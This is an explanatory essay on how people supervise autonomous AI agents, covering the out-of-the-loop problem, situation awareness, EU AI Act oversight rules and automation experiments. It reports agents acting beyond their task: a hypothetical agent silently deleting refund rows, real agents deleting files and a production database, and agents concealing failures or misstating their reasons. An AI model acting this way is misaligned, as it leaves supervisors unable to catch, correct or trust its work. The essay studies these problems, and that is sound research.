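# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents: The Out-of-the-Loop Problem and Layered Displays

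## What a supervisor of an AI agent has to know and do

Human oversight of automation means watching, approving, correcting or stopping a machine that carries out a task on someone's behalf. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and later in cars. They found that people who supervise automation, rather than doing the task themselves, often lose track of it and respond poorly when it fails. They call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It may also affect people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing their own actions. An agent's supervisor is the person responsible for overseeing it.

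Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks an agent to combine three years of sales records from two old databases, clean them up and forecast next year's revenue. The analyst answers one question about file formats and leaves for a meeting. Four hours later the forecast is ready, the charts look sensible and the automatic checks have all passed. The report comes with a 600-step trace, the record of the agent's plans, actions, tool results and stated reasons. At step 212 the agent found 4,100 rows in one database that had no match in the other and deleted them from the combined table. Those rows were refunds, so the forecast is too high. This is a silent error, one that produces no alarm, failed test or other visible sign, because none of the checks covered refunds. The analyst has about twenty minutes before someone asks for the forecast.

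Researchers documented the out-of-the-loop problem in people such as pilots and plant operators. Does it also predict how this analyst will do? Would a layered display help, with a brief overview on top and more detailed explanations that open on demand? The hope is that such a display would let the analyst stay informed without going back to watching every step, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

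### What the supervisor has to know

Answering both questions requires a way to describe what the analyst knows. The usual concept is situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, gives her definition as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen to them next. Endsley treats these as levels, each depending on the one below.

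In the analyst's case, perception means noticing that 4,100 rows are missing. Comprehension means seeing that the rows were refunds and that revenue without refunds is overstated. Projection means foreseeing that the purchasing team will use this forecast to order stock on Monday and will order too much. Awareness can fail at any of these levels. An analyst who spots the deletion may assume the rows were duplicates, which are harmless to delete. Another may understand that revenue is overstated but not know that the purchasing team uses the forecast.

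The supervisor also has to understand the agent. A pilot has to know what the aircraft and the autopilot are each doing, and these can differ. Likewise, the analyst has to know both the state of the sales table and how the agent treats rows it cannot match, because it will presumably treat them the same way in next month's data.

Endsley's account has critics. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, call situation awareness one of the most controversial topics in ergonomics and compare three models of it. One dispute is whether awareness belongs to one person, as Endsley's levels suggest, or to a whole system of people and equipment. This has some relevance to AI agents, because a trace holds much that the supervisor does not know but could look up. The three levels are still the most convenient way to describe what a particular person missed,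 and the rest of the vocabulary fits them easily.

### Falling out of the loop and taking over

The out-of-the-loop problem is the reduced ability of a person supervising automation to notice its failure, understand the situation and take over, usually compared with someone who does the task by hand. An analyst who had merged the two databases personally would have run into the unmatched rows, looked at a few, and seen the minus signs. The supervising analyst is predicted to do worse because of passive watching, trust and the feedback that automation removes. The combined result may not be worse, since the agent may make fewer mistakes than the analyst would, even if the analyst is less able to catch the ones it makes.

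The size of the problem should depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the information gathering, deciding and acting the machine does. A spreadsheet that highlights unmatched rows does some of the gathering and leaves the rest to the analyst. A program that recommends deleting those rows, then waits, also does some of the deciding. The agent in this case found the rows, chose a rule, applied it and went on to step 213, which puts it near the top of the scale.

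Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with a second task (a slow response to a tone probably means the main task is using up the person's attention), or with physical signs such as pupil size and heart rate. Automation is usually meant to lower workload, but the average can be misleading for a long delegated run, because the run may require no effort from the analyst for four hours and then leave them with 600 steps to get through in twenty minutes.

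Takeover is the supervisor's return to direct control or correction after the automation fails or asks for help. A pilot may have to do this in seconds, while the aircraft is still moving. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, discusses the remote supervisor of driverless cars, whose job is closer to the analyst's. This person is responsible for a fleet but does not watch it continuously. A vehicle in a critical situation interrupts whatever the supervisor is doing, but the vehicle itself makes any decision that cannot wait. The seminar's working group wanted the supervisor, before taking over, to know the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action.

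If the agent had paused at step 212, it could have sent the analyst much the same information: the number of unmatched rows, a sample of them, and a choice between keeping and deleting them. Because it did not pause, the analyst can take over only after noticing something unprompted, which is harder than taking over when asked.

Taking over from an agent may also mean restarting the task rather than continuing it by hand. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at work. One had found that giving an agent better information after it went wrong did not correct it, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Another pointed out that every repair requires another review, because the agent may have changed other things along the way.

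### Four points at which people oversee agents

So far the analyst's oversight has been limited to reading a finished report, but it could have begun earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and distinguished four forms of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan, watching during the run and reviewing afterwards. They describe the scheme as an organizing device, and it is useful as one, although it partly reflects their questions, which asked developers what they did before, during and after a run.

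A supervisor sets limits before the agent starts a task. Some developers kept a file of standing instructions that the agent reads each time, or a list of things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. The analyst could have prevented this error by barring the agent from deleting any row without permission. Such limits depend on someone having imagined the failure or already experienced it.

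The developer and the agent draft the plan together. The developer divides the job into small pieces that are easy to test, and sometimes writes the crucial lines of code by hand to show what is wanted. One developer learned the need for this after an agent, left alone, decided an important technical question one way in one part of a project and, hours later, another way elsewhere. It is hard to know how much detail a plan needs. For example, "merge the two tables" looks like a complete instruction to a developer who has not yet considered how to handle refunds.

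Watching during the run includes reading the log as it grows, pausing the agent, and answering approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one proposed action. The developers rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They relied on rough cues, such as an abnormally long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, and there is little reason to watch an agent that finishes quickly and produces output that is easy to check. If so, the interviews are weak evidence about how developers would supervise a four-hour run. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did.

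The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They compared old and new versions of files, ran tests and tried the software by hand. They checked much more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another, who was building a prototype for a demonstration, was content to let the agent "just run wild". Several found the agent's code harder to review than their own, and one described their grasp of code they had not written as "very surface level".

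Of the supervisor's tasks, only watching the agent during a run closely resembles the work of a pilot or plant operator. In both cases a process is under way, the supervisor can still change its course, and a late response is worse than an early one. Setting limits is more like writing the operating manual, agreeing a plan is like a briefing before the flight, and reviewing afterwards is closer to auditing. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the working group on human factors made a similar distinction. It described the problems of oversight at run time as "old human factors wine in a new bottle", but left open what difficulties people face when overseeing at other times, as auditors do, and suggested that they need different tools.

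This matters for the first of the two questions, because the analyst who comes back after lunch is a reviewer. Most predictions from automation research concern someone who was present while the system ran. The reviewer has some advantages over that person, since the finished table no longer changes and the trace can be reread. But the reviewer has no memory of the run, and by then some actions can no longer be corrected. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted files and, in one widely reported incident, a production database. The older findings may not all apply to a reviewer, but it would be a mistake to assume that none do, because the reviewer still has to notice, understand and correct errors.

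### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law, in Article 14 of its AI Act. The article covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for uses such as hiring and border control as well as AI built into certain regulated products. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

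- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Much of this describes perception, comprehension and takeover in legal language. No separate item covers projection, although understanding a system's limits may involve some of it.

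Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

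A sales forecast is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the agent that produced it might if the same product can also screen job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft guidelines as bringing general-purpose agents under the high-risk rules unless their documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. Even where those rules apply, Article 14 would be an awkward fit for agents. In a talk summarized by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the article concerns oversight during use by someone able to intervene, which is only part of what people do to keep AI in check. She listed its application to more autonomous agents among the open questions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the clause on automation bias, finding that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and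 context as causes of the bias. An analyst who is fully aware of the tendency to over-rely on agents may still have only twenty minutes to check 600 steps.

### How researchers measure what a supervisor knows

A requirement that people "properly understand" a system needs a way to check whether they do. Researchers measure situation awareness in two main ways, which do not always give the same result.

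In the first, a person works in a simulator until the experimenter freezes it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The person then answers questions at all three levels. An air traffic controller might have to say where each aircraft is, which two are too close together, and which will leave the sector next. The simulator has stored the true state, so the experimenter can score each answer as right or wrong. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

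The other way is to ask people to rate their own awareness, usually on a set of scales after the task. This is easy to do, interrupts nothing and works outside a simulator. But an analyst who never noticed the missing refunds would have no reason to give a low rating. Self-ratings reflect confidence, which can come from a smooth run or a tidy report as easily as from knowledge. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but by their own account they were no judge of Go. A self-rating would have recorded their impression that the code looked right, but not their inability to judge it. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, listed among SA Technologies' publications, examines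 the gap between the two kinds of measure.

Frozen simulations also have drawbacks. The pause may disturb the task, the experimenter has to pick the right questions, and the answers depend on memory. The reliance on memory is a particular problem with AI agents, because supervisors don't need to remember what happened at step 212 if they can find it in ten seconds, and layered displays are designed to make that quick. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time how long a correct answer takes. This also measures whether people know where to look, but the experimenter still supplies the question, whereas the analyst with the forecast would have to think of asking about refunds.

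## Why supervisors of automation lose track, and what this predicts for AI agents

The analyst never thought to ask about refunds, partly because the agent had taken over the work in which the question would have come up. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and argued that automating a process can make its human operator's job harder. Researchers still build on her argument.

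### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, however poorly they fit together. In practice, the operator watches for the machine to go wrong and then takes over or calls someone more experienced. Such failures are rare, and handling them is harder than the routine work the machine now does.

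Taking over from automation requires abilities that operators used to acquire by doing the job, including manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who now only watches may perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

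Operators also need to understand how the process behaves. People learn this mainly by trying something and seeing the result, and they recall poorly what they seldom use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need knowledge of the current situation, including predictions and partly formed decisions about the process, which take time to build up. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

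Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier than takeover. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring also requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), discussing Bainbridge's paper, points out that an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

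Bainbridge's most serious objection is that nobody can check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because designers install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make them, it is not obvious why it should be good enough to approve them. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

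Much of this argument is reasoning, supported by scattered studies and the occasional anecdote, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. The argument also applies mainly to processes that cannot simply be stopped. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and both points matter for AI agents.

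### Six proposed causes

Later researchers tried to separate the causes, which act over different periods, from minutes to years. A remedy for one cause may not help with another.

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, so the decrement is not a matter of laziness. It would affect an analyst who read the agent's trace live for four hours, but not one who spent that time in a meeting.

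Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants, and it develops as people use machines that work. In a 1993 experiment described by Gouraud and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues put non-pilots in a flight simulation. Participants noticed more than 70% of engine problems when they monitored the engines by hand. When automation monitored the engines while participants also steered and managed fuel, they noticed far fewer of the failures it missed. Their detection did not drop when supervising the automation was their only task, so they were evidently able to supervise it but were attending to their other tasks.

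*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Users checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a rush, or after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Interviews cannot establish whether this was complacency, because that depends on how reliable the AI was.

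Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task, whether on purpose or not. Unlike complacency, it can happen without the person having decided to trust the machine. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that it takes up 24% to 60% of people's time. In one simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no need to interact with the system, and they tended not to use the free time to plan ahead. It is unclear whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the reverse.

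When people go from doing a task to supervising it, they shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone doing a task makes a plan, chooses an action and sees whether the result is as expected, whereas a supervisor mostly compares what is on the screen with what ought to be there. Endsley and Kiris judged this shift to be the most likely cause of the reduced situation awareness in their 1995 experiment. If they are right, paying attention is not enough. An analyst could read all 600 steps carefully without ever expecting the table to contain refunds.

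Automation can also give people poorer feedback. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Displays can also leave out necessary information. Gouraud and colleagues describe an airliner crash in France in which the pilots had set the descent in the wrong units. The units were marked on the selection button but not on the display. An AI agent that cannot open a file and uses last month's copy without reporting it similarly hides a fault from its supervisor.

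Loss of skill is the slowest of the six. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how an organization's managers could foresee this loss and accept it. In the model, skilled people and an automated checker both help to find errors. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra skill while the checker works, so the organization pays for less practice. With the best checker in the paper's numerical illustration, the organization catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Retraining then narrows the gap to six percentage points within ten periods. Finding out how fast real skills fade would require measurements of people.

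### The automation conundrum

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, summarized this research as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what matters and be able to take over. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) defines more automation as automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, operates at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks. The analyst's agent, which ran for four hours and took 600 steps, meets most of these criteria.

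Feeling unsure is a poor guide to when a supervisor needs to look harder. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley reports that people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little correlation with measurements of it.

The conundrum combines autonomy and reliability, which can vary separately. An agent may work alone for hours and still make mistakes every day, which would give its supervisor plenty of practice and good reason to check. The prediction is most worrying for agents that are both highly autonomous and highly reliable. It is about the supervisor and does not imply more accidents.

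### A worse supervisor and a safer system

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions a day, and its supervisor spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, or 100 minutes in all. At first, one action in 100 is wrong, and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors. A later version gets one action in 2,000 wrong, or about one every ten working days, and the supervisor catches only 30% of the errors.

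| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 2 | 0.1 |
| Errors caught per day | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Errors missed per day | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Review time per caught error | about 63 minutes | about 3,333 minutes |

The supervisor has become much worse at catching errors, yet missed errors have fallen by more than four-fifths. Even without review, only 0.1 of the later agent's errors would get through each day, a quarter of the number that got past the careful supervisor of the earlier agent. Each error caught now takes much more review time. The supervisor checks 33 days of actions to catch one error, which is worthwhile only if a missed error takes more than about 56 hours to fix.

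The table counts all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. If the remaining errors do more than 5.7 times as much harm on average as the earlier ones, the later arrangement is more dangerous. This could happen if developers fix the obvious mistakes first, or if people give a trusted agent bigger jobs, such as placing the stock order as well as forecasting sales. Endsley mentions a related idea that the researcher Chris Wickens calls the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can make the outcome of unusual ones more catastrophic.

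*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a supervisor's checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up a defect. The best time to spend checking a draft is κ × ln(*q* ÷ *t*), where *q* is the share of drafts with a defect, κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, and *t* is the value of *q* below which checking is not worthwhile. This threshold equals κ ÷ (*c* − *R*), where *c* is the time lost to a missed defect and *R* is the time it takes to repair one that the checker finds. If a defect takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with once missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 11.5 minutes per draft when 8.5% of drafts have a defect, and zero when fewer than 0.85% do.

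A drop in checking is therefore not proof of complacency. Over-trust still does harm in this model. With the same numbers, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the damage from missed defects, provided the true error rate is well above the threshold. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. The error rate is also hard to know. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find nothing wrong. Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

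### How agents differ from classic automation

Researchers developed the theory for machines that control physical processes. AI agents differ from these machines in several ways, some of which help the supervisor.

People can often pause an agent or undo its work. Work on a sales table can wait, unlike an aircraft in flight. This weakens the vigilance decrement, because nobody has to watch live, and it gives a rusty or uninformed supervisor time to catch up. It does not help with silent errors, which give nobody a reason to pause, or with actions that nobody can undo. Besides deleted files, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists unauthorized payments and the exposure of private data among the risks. Deadlines can also limit the time supervisors have to catch up. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that some developers have to meet deadlines while overseeing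 agents across several tasks and projects.

Agents' errors often concern meaning and intent, which are harder to attach an alarm to than a temperature with a known safe range. Deleting unmatched rows is a valid operation, and it was wrong here only because of what the rows were and what the forecast was for. This makes poor feedback a bigger problem. Passive reading and lost skill also do more harm, because spotting such an error takes understanding. Vigilance experiments are a less useful guide, since people in them usually know what signal they are looking for. Bainbridge's operator had to judge decisions that the computer was better at making, but the analyst has the advantage of knowing more than the agent about the purpose of the forecast.

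One person may also run several agents. Parasuraman's experiment suggests that this will make supervisors more complacent, because participants became complacent only when they had other tasks. The supervisor also has to remember what each agent is doing. Boredom may be less of a problem, although a supervisor who stops watching one agent won't necessarily turn to another. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

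Finally, an agent describes its own work, which could make feedback much better than in older automation. An analyst can ask the agent what happened to the unmatched rows, which a plant operator in 1983 could not do with a controller. But a good description can encourage complacency. Endsley argues that fluent text hides the cues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. That argument was about the chatbots of 2023, which were much weaker than today's agents, but it depends on the form of the answer, not on how often the answer is wrong. The description may also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that concealed failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. Even a true description can mislead. "Removed 4,100 unmatched records" is accurate but makes the removal sound routine. Bainbridge also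 worried that operators might learn little from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

The older theory is therefore least informative about sudden takeovers, which agents seldom require. It is more informative about an error that raises no alert far into a long run, when the supervisor has other work and a reassuring report to read.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

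Mitchell and colleagues think this situation gets worse over time because supervising an agent wears down the abilities it requires. In their paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent pursues a goal, answers approval prompts, checks the results and tries to foresee side effects, all at once. After enough prompts, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task.

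Training could make this worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. A tired supervisor approves plans that sound confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour, without anyone intending it, agents with smooth summaries and simplified plans, which receive even less scrutiny. Some evidence supports parts of this loop, such as users' preference for models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a possibility.

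The paper answers three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The distinction between results and actions is a good one. The paper also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, which is weak evidence about supervising an agent.

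Mitchell and colleagues only partly accept the objection that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Users rarely study explanations closely, and understanding them takes the same judgement that heavy use of agents may erode. Nor can any display cure fatigue after a long session. Mitchell and colleagues would add breaks, job rotation, regular work without AI, and planted errors to test whether supervisors still catch mistakes. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors might avoid this if supervisors know they are part of a drill, but supervisors might then mistake real errors for drills.

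The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that systems trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the humans involved. Their reply does not rule out a weaker objection, that human review can add little even when the agent is imperfect. In the worked example, the supervisor of the later agent caught three errors in 100 days. Whether that supervisor is worth having depends on whether the errors are serious and whether a person can catch the serious ones.

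The paper's main weakness is that much of its evidence comes from chatbot use, essay writing, interviews and self-reports. This evidence suggests what relying on AI may do to people, which is not quite the same as what overseeing it does. An analyst who merges a sample of the rows by hand every week is both overseeing the agent and keeping in practice.

### Predictions for AI agents

If the theory carries over to AI agents, researchers should find the following.

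1. Supervisors catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as those errors become rarer, even if the errors are just as easy to see and the time for review stays the same. If supervisors are merely economizing, they will check more once they learn the true error rate and the cost of a miss. Complacent supervisors will still check too little.
2. Supervisors miss far more errors of meaning that pass every test than errors that cause a visible failure, and feel about as confident when they have missed one as when the work is sound.
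3. A supervisor with several agents, or with other work to do, catches fewer of each agent's errors than a supervisor with one agent, even with equal review time per action.
4. People who made the main decisions in the plan, or did part of the task themselves, catch more errors than people who only read the trace.
5. After months of delegating a task, people are worse at finding errors in it unaided than colleagues who kept practising, and a better display does not close the gap.

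## Laboratory experiments on taking over from automation

Psychologists have tested parts of these predictions by having people supervise automation in a simulator and then making the automation fail. Most participants were students, and the sessions usually lasted an hour or two. But the experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as how much the machine decides, and knows exactly when it failed.

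### Losing comprehension but not perception

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment is still the most direct test of the out-of-the-loop problem. Students made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements, which ranged from the students deciding everything themselves to the system deciding everything. In the three intermediate arrangements, the system recommended a decision, acted once the student agreed, or acted unless the student objected. Then the system failed and the students had to decide without it.

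Students who had relied on the system took longer to decide after it failed than students who had worked by hand, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Both effects were worst under full automation and milder at intermediate levels of automation. The students' comprehension of the situation fell, but their perception of it did not. They could still report the facts on the screen but knew less about what those facts meant for the journey.

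This pattern is the main support for Endsley and Kiris's explanation that supervisors process information passively. If the students had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts as well. They also had no second task to distract them, and their workload did not differ reliably between arrangements. The argument is by elimination, though, since nobody observed passive processing directly. A slightly slower decision would hardly matter for the analyst with the sales forecast, but a loss of comprehension would, because the analyst could know that 4,100 rows are missing without seeing why that is a problem.

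Attention suffers when people have other work, as in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The experimenters also varied the automation's reliability. For some participants it caught the same share of engine problems throughout, while for others that share alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant automation noticed fewer of the problems it missed than the other group did. Both consistent performance and a low error rate may therefore make people complacent. An AI agent that does some jobs well and others badly might keep its supervisor more alert than one that does every job well, but only if the supervisor finds out about the bad results.

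### When automation improved awareness

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed the task with these functions split between person and computer in various ways, and the automation failed several times.

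Automating the last function, carrying out the chosen option, improved performance most while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it failed, which is the trade-off the theory predicts. When the computer selected the option, performance improved only slightly, but people had lower workload and higher situation awareness. The higher awareness is close to the opposite of the 1995 result, in which handing over decisions reduced comprehension.

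One plausible explanation is that choosing between options in a fast-moving task takes attention away from the display, so people have more time to look at it when a computer chooses. If so, the benefit should shrink when they have other work to do. Automation would then improve a supervisor's awareness if they used the spare time to follow the task, but reduce it if they used the time to answer email.

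People also performed worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either generated them alone. This is a reason for caution when drafting plans with an AI agent, though a rushed simulator task is a poor model of planning a project at a desk.

### Combining 18 experiments

Experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing Wickens's lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

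The experiments covered tasks as different as air traffic control and process control, so Onnasch and colleagues first needed a common way to compare degrees of automation. They used four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage or extended to a later stage. This let them rank the conditions within each experiment, with manual work at the bottom, but not measure how far apart two conditions were.

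They also ranked the results, giving conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when two rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match. If an experiment compared three degrees of automation and takeover was significantly worse only at the highest, its tau would be about −0.82, whether the highest degree delayed people by two seconds or by twenty. Finally, they averaged the taus.

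| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the predicted direction, but the individual results are mixed. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five of eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's. The method does not take the size of an effect into account, so a tau of −0.34 means that takeover tended to get worse, but not by how much.

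At least one entry in the pooled analysis is also puzzling, because it shows workload rising with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment (tau = +0.80), whereas they reported lower workload when the computer selected the options. If the sign is an error, the average for workload should be about −0.38, which would make the trade-off somewhat clearer.

The finding that seems most relevant to AI agents is that people tended to perform worse after a breakdown when the automation had been selecting actions as well as analysing information. Six of the experiments compared conditions with and without automated action selection, and their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern. An agent that decides to delete unmatched rows and then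 deletes them leaves people no part in either step.

However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own group in Berlin. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three increasingly automated decision aids with manual control. We can be fairly confident only that the boundary mattered in that group's simulated task. It is reasonable to guess that it matters elsewhere, since the 1995 experiment also suggests that making decisions helps people understand a situation.

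### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system with a computerized aid that ran at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close, and the crews had to deal with it.

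More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault, and it did not change their workload in the expected way. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, the rise was of borderline statistical significance. Slides from Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give a *p*-value of 0.05 for awareness in what appear to be the statistics for this experiment.

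The slides describe other simulator studies that also did not find the expected problems. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The reported statistics imply only about six participants, who were mostly engineers and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped with failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of what was happening, and shortlisted 17 for expert review. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

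Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also criticize the evidence for the lumberjack effect. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone but students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show no consistent trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that excluding them would make the effect look stronger, but only for tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. They are right that there was little research on professionals, but this is weaker evidence that professionals are immune, because the pooled analysis scored every non-significant difference as zero and some of the experiments were very small (one had six participants and another had three in each condition).

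Five objections came from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation:

- The valve failed, but the automation did not. A system that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, might well make them better at it.
- The awareness measure asked crews which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
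- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and did not soften their conclusion.

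The objection about awareness seems the strongest. Crews answered the questions after each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened, so their answers are weak evidence of what they knew when the valve stuck. The finding that awareness rose should probably be set aside. The objection about sample size is also sound, because a study of eight crews might detect a large effect but cannot rule out a moderate one. Every scenario also involved a valve fault, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one.

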